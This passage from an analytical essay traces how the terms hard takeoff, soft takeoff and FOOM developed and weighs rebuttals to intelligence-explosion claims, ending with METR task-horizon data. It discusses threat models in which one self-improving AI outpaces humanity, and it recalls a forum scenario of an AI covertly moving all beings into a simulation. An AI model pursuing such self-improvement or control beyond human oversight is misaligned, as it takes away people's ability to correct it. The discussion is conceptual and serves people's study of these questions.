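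This list has no separate entry for a lone AI that redesigns itself in a laboratory, although that later became the standard example of a hard takeoff. The sceptical outcome ranks above both slower routes.

### The definitions of 2005

Seven years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) gave the terms timescales. In a soft takeoff, the complete transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. He gave books by Kurzweil and Moravec as examples, along with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. A hard takeoff happens very quickly, "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". His example was Bear's story "Blood Music".

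A hundred hours is just over four days, so a takeoff lasting three months is neither hard nor soft by these definitions. The definition of a hard takeoff also combines two conditions that need not occur together. People might watch AI approach human level for twenty years and still see the last stage take four days.

Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. He thought a hard takeoff would be more like a natural disaster than a social change, with no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake. He imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or at the chaotic climax of an arms race.

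Vinge saw good arguments that banning research would be futile, so he suggested putting effort into intelligence amplification. Thousands of researchers already worked on it, and it might let people keep up with events as the runaway approached. He admitted that it might not slow the transition, but thought it could give people some thoughtful control. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, and that machines designed from scratch could be less destructive. Vinge accepted the point, and proposed encouraging public research and spreading its benefits as widely as possible, since secret military work could not be banned.

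Vinge was still discussing a "hard take-off" in an interview that Orban recorded in March 2008 (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*). But the numbers kept changing. Vinge gave looser ones in *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, an undated interview with the consulting firm Roland Berger, and the LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* entry gives others.

| Where the figures appear | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
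| Vinge, as Hanson quoted him in 1998 | About a century | No figure |
| Vinge, 2005 | Years | Perhaps less than 100 hours |
| Vinge, in the Roland Berger interview | Years or decades | A few months, or a few hours |
| LessWrong Wiki | Years or decades | Minutes, days or months |

A takeoff lasting ten years counts as soft in the last three lines of the table, but it is ten times faster than the soft takeoff Hanson quoted. Hard takeoffs stretched from days to months. So two people who both expect a "hard takeoff" may disagree by a factor of a thousand about how long it will last.

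### From hard takeoff to FOOM

By the early 2000s the terms were familiar to Extropians. In April 2002 a member called Spike recalled that people at Extro 5, the movement's 2001 conference, had discussed soft takeoff, hard takeoff and other models of the singularity. He described the hardest takeoff he knew of, which he thought Yudkowsky and others favoured. In the last few minutes before the singularity, an AI would write all the software it needed without human guidance, then move every sentient creature into a simulation so smoothly that nobody noticed. Spike asked "hard takeoff fans" whether he had got this right, and the word "fans" suggests that people had started to take sides. Yudkowsky replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name could do it.

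The vocabulary spread beyond Vinge and Yudkowsky. The LessWrong Wiki entry links to "Hard take off Hypothesis" by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, and to "The Age of Virtuous Machines" by J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Goertzel's title presents a hard takeoff as a hypothesis to argue for or against, whereas Vinge had introduced it as one heading in a list of scenarios.

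In September 2007, Yudkowsky's essay on the three schools described AI's feedback cycle as one that "goes FOOM", like nuclear fissions in a chain reaction. No earlier use of the word for AI has surfaced, though he may well have used it in conversation first. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, the word may imitate the sound of a substance expanding instantly to a huge volume. A copy of the wiki entry cites a post titled "Requirements for AI to go FOOM" for the term, but that post cannot be the origin because it appeared on LessWrong, which opened in 2009.

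In 2007, and for a short time afterward, FOOM meant more than a hard takeoff. Vinge defined a hard takeoff by how long the transition takes and how much warning people get, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky's FOOM also had a specific cause, which was that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement.

### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and its chapter titles show how loosely people were already using the words. Two chapters by Hanson are called "AI Go Foom" and "Emulations Go Foom", and one by Carl Shulman is called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". An emulation is a software copy of a human brain. It might speed up the economy enormously by thinking fast and being easy to copy, without redesigning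 itself. People were therefore using "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a chain reaction of self-improvement, for growth with a different cause.

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted "a discontinuity at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory". From then on, the AI could supply the important insights itself, instead of relying on human researchers, and use the results to produce more. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely because it would require many things to go exactly right.

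Yudkowsky had made a similar argument ten years earlier, in the 1998 debate. He expected a self-improving AI to develop in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He thought each gain in intelligence would either make the AI efficient enough to keep improving itself or fail to do so. Slow, steady improvement would happen only when people intervened or added computing power.

This is a reasonable argument for sudden spurts, but it doesn't show that they will be quick, because even a self-sustaining reaction is slow if each round takes years. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 1998 when he wrote that people might be able to watch the "snap" in slow motion. He based his estimate of the actual time on other considerations, including how fast future computers might be. In the same debate he said that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific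 abilities in five years, and that the singularity would then follow in "somewhere between one hour and one year".

One reader of the 2008 post objected that Yudkowsky seemed to think AI would be mostly "written in the code". If an AI's abilities came mainly from what it had learned, rewriting its code would be a less direct way to improve it. This was a good objection, because today's language models run on fairly short programs, and most of their ability lies in the billions of numbers set during training. An AI could still invent a better training method, but the training would take time and computing power.

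According to AISafety.info's summary of the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky thought it would be sudden and come from one AI improving itself, while Hanson thought it would be more gradual and spread across many participants. Even gradual change could be fast in Hanson's model of economic history, where another transition as large as either of the last two would cut the world economy's doubling time from about six years to between nine and sixteen days.

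They disagreed more about whether a single AI could leave everyone else behind. Hanson doubted it mainly because other people could use the leading AI's products, learn from how it works and share ideas with one another, so its advances would also help its rivals. In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Sandberg had asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. He guessed that the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy, because new technology needs specialists in so many fields.

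If Sandberg was right, a lone AI would have to do the work of at least a small nation. It might manage that by running millions of copies of itself, but only if it had enough hardware. The amount of spare computing power therefore matters, and neither side's general argument can be used to predict it.

### Three questions in one word

The LessWrong Wiki entry describes a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. These are answers to three separate questions:

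- **Duration:** how long does the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence take?
- **Continuity:** does ability rise through many small steps, or does it jump?
- **Locality:** does one project take off alone, or does the whole economy take off together?

The answers can come in almost any combination.

| Scenario | Duration | Continuity | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's self-improving AI | An hour to a year | Jumps | One AI |
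| Vinge's favourite in 1998, the awakening network | Very short | Jumps | Everywhere at once |
| Hanson's economy | Longer, though growth becomes very fast | Many small steps | The whole economy |
| A secret project that improves its AI steadily for fifteen years | Long | Many small steps | One project |
| Several companies training ever larger models | Perhaps a year | Many small steps | Several companies |

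The last scenario is a soft takeoff in continuity but a hard one in duration. Suppose that AI improves steadily as companies use more computing power for training. A training run of 3 × 10³³ calculations produces an AI that can transform the economy, and one of 10³⁴ produces a superintelligence. If companies make their largest runs four times bigger every year, the two are only about ten months apart. AI's abilities would grow without a sudden jump, but governments would have less than a year to react.

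In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

Christiano expects his slow takeoff to lead to hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling took four years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the doublings would fit into eight years. This "slow" takeoff could be faster than many people's idea of a fast one. Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely", according to AISafety.info.

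According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in a gradual takeoff AI's transformation of the world would become obvious before the situation turned catastrophic. Researchers could test AIs slightly below human level, and governments would have time to prepare. A smooth curve can still include an enormous change in how people live. On the post's graph of British economic output, the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve.

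Notes titled *Soft-hard takeoff* describe a mixed case in which AI visibly changes the world before one AI suddenly pulls ahead. People would have plenty of warning that AI mattered, but they might still have no time to experiment with different approaches to safety, because the AIs available for testing could be too unlike the dangerous one.

Christiano's measure also doesn't distinguish a takeoff in AI research from a takeoff in the economy. In the 1998 debate, Finney suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could use them, causing a "social shear" between people who rushed ahead and people who held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement. If Finney was right, AI might improve steadily for three years inside a few companies while the economy grew normally, and output might then double in one year. Christiano's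 measure would class this as a fast takeoff, even though the researchers had seen no sudden improvement in AI.

### From whether to how

In Vinge's taxonomy, "no singularity" was one of three outcomes and the second most likely. The LessWrong Wiki entry has only two headings, soft takeoff and hard takeoff, so anyone who chooses between them has already accepted that a takeoff will happen.

These terms suited people who wanted to make superintelligence safe. They had mostly decided that it was possible, and how it arrived would affect what they should do. People could correct mistakes during a soft takeoff, but they would have to finish the safety work before a hard takeoff began. But the terms didn't clearly cover the view of someone who agreed with Vinge's second scenario, that software would get too complicated. Some people called their position "slow takeoff" when they meant there would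 never be a singularity, which made the term even harder to interpret.

By October 2010 softness had become a matter of degree. The wiki entry's references include a blog post by Sandberg whose address contains the words "why early singularities are softer". Hardware is one reason an early singularity might be softer. If researchers discover how to build human-level AI while computers are still expensive, they can run only a few copies, and progress must wait for more machines. If they discover it twenty years later, and the price of computing has halved every two years, they can immediately run about a thousand times as many copies on the same budget. The LessWrong Wiki entry calls such a surplus a resource overhang and attributes to Yudkowsky the view that it makes a hard takeoff more likely. On this argument, slow progress in AI software could lead to a harder takeoff later.

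### Recent usage

An October 2025 copy of LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* entry uses "soft" and "hard" as synonyms for "slow" and "fast", and FOOM as a casual name for takeoff in general. By its definition, a takeoff ends when an AI is both superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilisation.

AISafety.info distinguishes hard versus soft takeoff from two related contrasts, fast versus slow and continuous versus discontinuous, and notes that a continuous takeoff can still become very fast. It uses FOOM more or less as a synonym for hard takeoff, and it doesn't treat self-improvement as a requirement for a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky himself now thinks that ordinary work by human researchers may produce large enough leaps to make self-improvement unnecessary.

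Some writers have proposed "smooth" and "sharp" for the shape of the curve, and "long" and "short" for the duration. One objection is that "short takeoff" is easily confused with "short timelines", the usual phrase for the belief that advanced AI will arrive soon. Someone could expect no important change until 2070 and still expect a short takeoff, with the whole transition taking a month.

Altman used "takeoff" without an adjective in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, when he wrote that "the takeoff has started". If he was right, it was not a hard takeoff by Vinge's 2005 definition, because it was not complete within a hundred hours.

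## Rebuttals aimed at one claim and used against another

Critics have used the word "singularity" about as loosely as its supporters have. A good argument against one of the three claims often appears under a title that dismisses all three, and readers then use it against people who never made that claim.

A rebuttal counts only against those of the three claims that depend on the premise it denies. For example, an essay on the website of the Institute for Advanced Study dismisses talk of a technological singularity on the grounds that nobody can extend an exponential beyond the range where it holds, and that even Moore's law is now levelling off. The essay denies that the trend in computer chips will continue. Anyone who dates the singularity by extending that trend, as Vinge did in 1993, needs it to continue. Kurzweil uses the broader trend in computing power per dollar, so his argument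 can survive the end of Moore's law if something replaces it.

Good's argument does not depend on the trend. He drafted it before Gordon Moore stated his law, and it requires only a machine better than its designers at designing machines. Slower progress in chips might delay that machine by decades, but would not show that the machine couldn't build a better one.

### Modis's S-curves

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* has a broader title than its argument supports. In the first sentence of the abstract, Modis limits himself to the singularity "as described in Ray Kurzweil's book". He denies that exponential growth can continue for as long as Kurzweil's strong claim requires, so his rebuttal does apply to that claim.

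Modis's S-curves would count against Good only if there were a ceiling on the ability to design intelligent machines. If Modis's estimate applied to that ability, it could grow only 7-fold to 14-fold from here. In Chalmers's example, where each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the loop would then stop after 20 to 27 generations instead of reaching 49. That would be a serious objection, but Modis's curves describe oil production, transistors, population, economic output and releases of Microsoft Windows, and we can't infer the ceiling on machine intelligence from any of these.

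His second argument is that society keeps runaway trends under control without anyone planning it. In the United States, annual deaths from car accidents rose until the mid-1920s, then stayed at around 24 per 100,000 people for some sixty years, even though the number of cars kept growing. This could apply to an intelligence explosion, because a general reluctance to build better machines is one of Chalmers's defeaters. But Americans had a couple of decades to react to the car. They might have time to react to a ten-year takeoff, but not to a hundred-hour one.

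Near the end of the chapter, Modis writes that believers in the singularity measure intelligence by speed of calculation, although Vinge had insisted that strong superhumanity involves more than speed. Modis then argues that machines could not take over from us. They would have to study us to learn how living bodies work, but they would need bodies of their own to do so, and they could not build those without that knowledge. None of the three claims requires a takeover, and the circular dependency is easy to break, since engineers already build working robots without understanding how human bodies heal themselves.

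Eden, Moor and colleagues printed two replies after the chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. In one, Vinge defined the singularity as "exactly the rise, through technology, of superhuman intelligence" and wrote that the critical question was how much computing power and software this would take. On his definition, an S-curve matters only if it levels off too low to produce such a mind. This is the right reply because he identifies the premise that would have to fail.

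Kurzweil said Modis was attacking a straw man. He agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, and said that his law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, so economic output, car accidents, AIDS and nuclear power had nothing to do with his thesis. He was right about car accidents. But Modis had compared his own graph of American economic output with one in Kurzweil's book, and in 2001 Kurzweil had applied the law to any evolutionary process.

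Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the singularity was about the speed of change. When Modis criticised claims about growth curves, Kurzweil answered in part by giving a different "primary definition", the time when we greatly enhance our intellects by merging with our technology. This definition does not depend on any particular growth curve.

Modis does something similar in the other direction in his twenty-year update. The milestones predicted by the exponential haven't appeared, and he treats this as confirmation that the concept of a singularity isn't needed. Yet he suggests that the milestone he expects around 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Good thought that a large enough achievement in AI would start the intelligence explosion.

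An S-curve rebuttal can fail even when it is aimed at the right claim. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that S-curves often fit past data well but predict the future poorly unless the data already extend past the inflection point. Before that point, the data contain little information about where the curve will level off.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives a recent example. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to a graph of AI capabilities from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The post puts the team's forecast at the top of a list of premature predictions that a trend would flatten.

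If the Wharton forecast had been right, it would have been evidence against smooth acceleration and might have meant that human-level AI would arrive later. It would have been much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because people led the research behind the systems on METR's graph. An S-curve fitted to that graph mainly shows how far human researchers are getting, whereas Good's claim is about what happens once machines are the better researchers. For the same reason, a curve that keeps rising is not evidence of an intelligence explosion. When the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, he used more relevant evidence, namely how AI performs on research tasks.

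### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves began with the event-horizon claim but argued against a different claim, about the date of the singularity. According to the excerpt in *Existential risk from AI*, they explained that futurists call the tipping point a singularity because nobody can predict what happens after it.

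AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date, would require science to speed up enormously, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, which Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example: the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find between neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more.

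The brake applies to two of the claims. Kurzweil's law requires each gain in knowledge to speed up the next, and Good's loop requires each better designer to make further progress instead of getting stuck on a harder problem. Both fail if problems get harder quickly enough. As with other forms of diminishing returns, the rate at which problems get harder determines whether the brake prevents an explosion or only slows it, and an example from neuroscience does not establish that rate for AI research.

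The part about the brain counts against a narrower claim, that AI will come from neuroscience, which Kurzweil largely expected. But engineers built today's language models by training them on text, without a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. That is closer to the third route, and Good's argument works the same way for any route.

The rebuttal does not affect the event-horizon claim. Allen and Greaves defined the singularity by its unpredictability and wrote that they "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur", so they concede that claim.

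Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but apparently had not read it, since Allen cited only his 2001 essay. *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), a blog's excerpt from the same reply, adds that he wrote the book to answer such criticisms, including that the brain is too complicated. He also argued that the genome contains too little information to specify a separate design for every circuit in the brain. That argument is relevant to the example of the brain, but it doesn't show that research in general gets easier as knowledge grows.

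### Walsh's six arguments

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, avoided Allen and Greaves's problem by using a single meaning throughout. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) defines the singularity as the point where a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. This is the intelligence explosion. Walsh gives six arguments against it, but not all of them are about that claim.

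| Walsh's argument | Premise it denies | What needs the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Faster hardware is enough to make a machine more intelligent | Forecasts that treat hardware speed as intelligence |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is a special tipping point | The intelligence explosion, but only in part |
| Meta-intelligence | A system that is good at a task will also be good at improving itself | The intelligence explosion |
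| Diminishing returns | Each generation improves by about the same fraction as the last | The intelligence explosion and accelerating change |
| Limits of intelligence | Minds far above ours are possible | The intelligence explosion and the event horizon |
| Computational complexity | Enough computing power will solve any problem | None of the three claims |

The example of a dog whose mind runs faster comes from Vinge, as Walsh acknowledges, so it cannot count against Vinge's idea of a superhuman mind. It is a good objection to the view that faster chips will produce intelligence without better software.

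In the second argument, Walsh points out that human intelligence is one stretch of a spectrum running from cockroaches upwards, and that nobody says whether a machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest. But human level matters to Good because humans currently do the designing. Walsh's better point is that people may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the loop, whereas Chalmers assumes in his premises that they are.

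Walsh's meta-intelligence argument addresses the intelligence explosion most directly. He noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but that these gains had not improved deep learning itself. Human researchers had improved it, with difficulty. People, too, find it much easier to get better at one task than at learning in general.

Walsh's argument directly denies Chalmers's proportionality thesis. It is most convincing for systems like the speech recognisers Walsh had in mind, because recognising speech is not AI research. When a system's task is to write and test AI software, the gap between doing the task and improving the method is much smaller, so the argument needs new evidence.

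The sixth argument is mathematically sound, but no claim about the singularity requires it to be false. Some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponential improvements in hardware hardly help. If a computer can just check every ordering of 20 items, one that is 34 billion times faster can do so for only 27 items. Other problems are undecidable, which means no program can solve every case, however fast it runs. But human engineers face the same limits and still design better computers, and Good's machine only has to do that job better than they do. The argument is more useful against the strong event-horizon claim, because we can infer from it something that even a superhuman mind could not do.

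*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) collects replies to Walsh. It answers his argument that intelligence may have limits by citing Bostrom's point that a machine might think a million times faster than a person. But Walsh's argument was about how good thinking can get, not its speed. The reply is therefore open to his first argument, that a dog thinking a million times faster would still have only a dog's intelligence.

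Walsh's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and denied only that there would be a runaway. Yampolskiy (2017) noticed this in *The Singularity May Be Near*, which goes through all six of Walsh's arguments and reaches similar conclusions, but puts more weight on the singularity happening. The two would hardly disagree under the definition Vinge gave in his reply to Modis, which equates the singularity with superhuman intelligence. By that definition, Walsh had forecast a singularity for between 2046 and 2056, only slightly later than Kurzweil's date.

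### Chollet's case against the explosion

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, named his target in the title of his 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. It also circulates with a more modest word, as in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a copy that opens with Good's 1965 passage. Yudkowsky, who wrote a reply, found the essay mostly on-point, according to MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

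In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's own summary of his essay. Chollet argues that intelligence is situational, so there is no general intelligence. He also argues that our environment, rather than our brains, limits what we can do, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation, not in individual heads. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was annoyed by the essay, lists further steps in its argument. Chollet cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no method beats brute-force search on randomly chosen problems. He also observes that extraordinarily intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and that humans do not recursively improve themselves.

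These steps are aimed at different premises. The theorem would count against a claim that a machine could be better at every possible problem, but Good's argument only needs a machine that is better at designing machines in the real world. The point about general intelligence has little force against the version of Chalmers's argument that doesn't rely on that concept.

The point about exceptional people does count against the proportionality thesis. If a large gain in intelligence brings only a small gain in results, each machine will improve its successor by less than Good expected. Aaronson objects that von Neumann, Newton and Einstein are obvious counterexamples. They show how much one mind can contribute, but all three relied on earlier mathematics and science, which is Chollet's point about civilisation.

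Chollet's view of civilisation is strongest against the scenario that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about, in which one machine improves itself alone. It is weaker against a loop that runs through many laboratories, companies and factories, because a civilisation of machines could also store what it learns. To rule out that loop, Chollet must also claim that even a whole civilisation will not speed up. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects AI and civilisation to increase human intelligence, but at a linear pace, as in other sciences.

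If science advances at a linear pace, Kurzweil's law is also wrong, so Chollet's argument applies to more than the claim in his title. But whether the pace is linear depends on the measure used, as with chess ratings. Either way, his argument doesn't refute the event-horizon claim, because it is about how minds improve, not whether anyone could predict them.

### The charge of religion

Some critics say belief in the singularity is a religion. Eden reports that people use the phrase "rapture of the nerds" to mock the whole idea as one more apocalyptic fantasy, and that several contributors to his book treated it as a religious idea. Modis wrote of a "cult" and "pseudo-science". The biologist P. Z. Myers, quoted in *i robot*, called Kurzweil's theories "New Age spiritualism" and thought they were closer to a deluded religious movement than to science.

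The charge that people believe in the singularity for reasons such as fear of death does not deny a premise of any of the three claims. Even if everyone who expected an intelligence explosion did so out of fear, a machine might still be able to design a better machine. The charge does weaken arguments from the number of believers, because if people would believe in the singularity whatever the facts were, that number is no evidence of whether it will happen.

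A more careful version is that believers lack adequate reasons and are relying on faith. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues make this claim in the title of their chapter for Eden and colleagues, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic". This criticism is about confidence and could apply to any of the claims. Critics still have to show which premise lacks evidence, and once they do, the comparison with religion adds nothing. Myers also accused Kurzweil of misunderstanding basic biology. This could be checked, and if it is true, it weakens Kurzweil's forecasts about brains and ageing, whatever his motives.

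The comparison fits the strong event-horizon claim best, because answering every objection with "nobody can know what happens then" makes the belief hard to criticise, as Sandberg complained in the 1990s. It fits Modis's main target worst, because Kurzweil gives dates and figures that can turn out wrong, and some have.

Other critics argue against the plots of films. Eden complains that they often take on *The Terminator*, in which a hostile machine sends robots to hunt people down, and sometimes attribute such plots to authors who had explicitly rejected them. These critics deny that machines would hate us, but none of the three claims assumes that they would. Eden notes that writers who worry about superintelligence mostly fear indifference, not malice. Similarly, the objection that the machines in *The Matrix* chose a poor source of electricity applies only to that film's plot.

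Thorstad avoids these mistakes by saying whose version of the argument he is attacking. He lists Good, Solomonoff, Chalmers and Bostrom among its defenders, so his objections about diminishing returns apply to an argument that someone has actually made.

### When defenders change the claim

Supporters make the reverse mistake of offering evidence for a modest claim as if it supported an ambitious one. The introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses* describes an "Argument from Acceleration", which advocates base on trends in computing and economics. It starts from the premise that technology has long been accelerating and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades. But that would not guarantee a singularity as the same introduction defines it, which is either an intelligence explosion or the arrival of posthumans who have overcome ageing and disease.

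*AGI Safety Literature Review* says that von Neumann had already called "this intelligence explosion" a singularity, and cites Ulam. But Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, so the citation makes von Neumann appear to support Good's idea, which he may never have done.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, avoids treating claims about accelerating change as claims about an intelligence explosion. They argue that the explosion can begin only once the first AGI exists, so the years spent developing it should not count. They also require that AGI to compete with the best human minds. On their account, rapid progress before that point might bring the explosion closer, but it cannot show that one has started.

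A defender can also answer an objection by switching to a different claim. Hanson complained about this on 11 September 1998, during the debate between Finney and colleagues on the Extropians list. He wrote that many people saw big, fast change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Discussions soon broke up into lists of possibilities, and "no one view is subject to enough critical analysis to really make progress". He had tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's concept, but many preferred to defend their own.

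Hanson had argued that progress in AI seemed to depend on many small insights that take years to accumulate. John Clark asked what would happen if the rate of discovery rose astronomically. He added that AI was only one path to the singularity, that nanotechnology was another and quantum computers might be a third, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere". But these paths could lead to different places. Nanotechnology could transform manufacturing without producing a superhuman mind, so it can't support a claim about AI. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate of discovery should rise so much.

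A week later, Hanson examined Yudkowsky's argument for explosive growth. In Yudkowsky's example, as in Chalmers's later speed explosion, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last once computers do the design work. Hanson took this to mean that the doubling time depends on how much thinking goes into the research. He objected that if all of humanity's thinking counted, hardware should have improved much faster as the world's population tripled after 1930, and it hadn't.

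Yudkowsky answered that the example was an illustration, not a technical argument. He then asked whether Hanson would accept that in a million or a billion years the world would look to us as if it had gone through a strong singularity, "Just in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed". He wrote that anyone who accepted this believed in the singularity but wanted it to happen at a comfortable pace.

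But Hanson had objected to the speed. He had already allowed that our descendants in a billion years might be very hard to imagine, and this is not evidence of how quickly computers will improve once they design themselves. Yudkowsky did return to speed in the next paragraph, arguing that positive feedback would make the human rate of progress irrelevant. He could also have challenged Hanson's facts. By Kurzweil's later figures, computing power per dollar was doubling three times as fast in 2001 as it had before 1950, which is roughly what the model predicts for a population that triples. The match may well be a coincidence, but citing it would have addressed the objection.

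Yudkowsky recognised the wider problem, and about two hours after that message he posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible. In it the singularity appears to Vinge as something unknowable, to the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler as complete control over matter, to Hanson as a revolution that will follow the laws of economics, and to Yudkowsky as intelligence, because he loves intelligence. He wrote that "the Singularity was known to many after their own prejudices" and that they were still debating.

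In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) tried to prevent confusion about which claims a rebuttal addresses by listing what they were not claiming. They defend three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that the result could be disastrous if uncontrolled and hugely beneficial if controlled. They do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that better hardware determines progress in software, that faster computers necessarily think faster, that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, or even that progress in AI will speed up. Their argument does not require the machines to be conscious. They also avoid detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is unlikely to come true even if each step is probable. For example,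 if a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 35 per cent.

This list shows that Modis's S-curves and Walsh's fast-thinking dog do not refute Muehlhauser and Salamon. But evidence against something they don't assume can still count against them. If chips stopped improving and AI research slowed for decades, human-level AI before 2100, the first of their three claims, would become less likely.

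## What evidence bears on each claim

Sandberg argued in 2010 that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. If so, accelerating change is the only one of the three claims the data can test. He also suggested watching for two signs: a feedback loop with increasing returns, and progress towards mental capital that people can copy cheaply, such as a trained AI. He offered both as evidence about accelerating change, but Good's loop also depends on them. AI companies have since begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

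| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Doubling times get shorter. For the strong claim, forecasts made by extending the curve come true | Doubling times get longer although spending still rises, or extended curves miss badly |
| Intelligence explosion | AI's own work speeds up AI research, and the pace keeps rising even without more staff or computing power | AI does most of the research, but the pace stays level or falls |
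| Event horizon | Forecasters lose their skill on questions that superhuman systems decide, and keep it on others | Forecasters go on predicting the broad results of what such systems do |

### Task horizons and the capabilities index

METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, or grown about 3.6-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, or grown about 17-fold a year.

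Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so growth is faster than exponential if its doubling time shrinks. But if the doubling time drops only once, from 196 days to 89, the record is two periods of exponential growth, the second faster than the first. Kurzweil's double exponential requires the doubling time to keep falling, and hyperbolic growth requires it to fall to zero by a definite date. Two fits with different starting years are not enough to distinguish these three patterns.

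The size of the bend is also uncertain. With its older set of 170 tasks, METR had found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new set has 228 tasks, which METR thinks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. The figure for Opus 4.5 could be anything from 170 to 729 minutes. A later METR fit on Dror Poleg's chart, with data to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023, so the faster recent growth doesn't depend on one edition of the data.

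The strong claim requires the curve to be good enough for forecasting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months before Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 60 minutes. From there, a doubling time of 196 days predicts about 157 minutes for Opus 4.5, and one of 89 days predicts about 500. The measured 320 minutes implies a doubling time of about 113 days. The slower trend was only about four months behind after nine months, so the error matters little over that period. But over five years, doubling every 113 days instead of every 196 makes the predicted horizon more than a hundred times longer.

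Even a doubling time that kept shrinking would not show that AI was improving itself. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the horizon to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. Suppose an AI makes ten errors that it fails to catch in every 100 hours of work, at random, and any one of them ruins the task. It then completes half of all tasks that are 6.9 hours long. If engineers remove one of those ten errors each year, the horizon is 13.9 hours after five years, 69 hours after nine and infinite after ten. This growth is hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity, even though people made all the improvements and removed errors at a constant rate.

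The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. According to the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can score a model that hasn't been run on every benchmark. The method resembles Elo ratings in chess, with the benchmark as the opponent, so a straight-line rise in the index means exponential growth in the odds of success.

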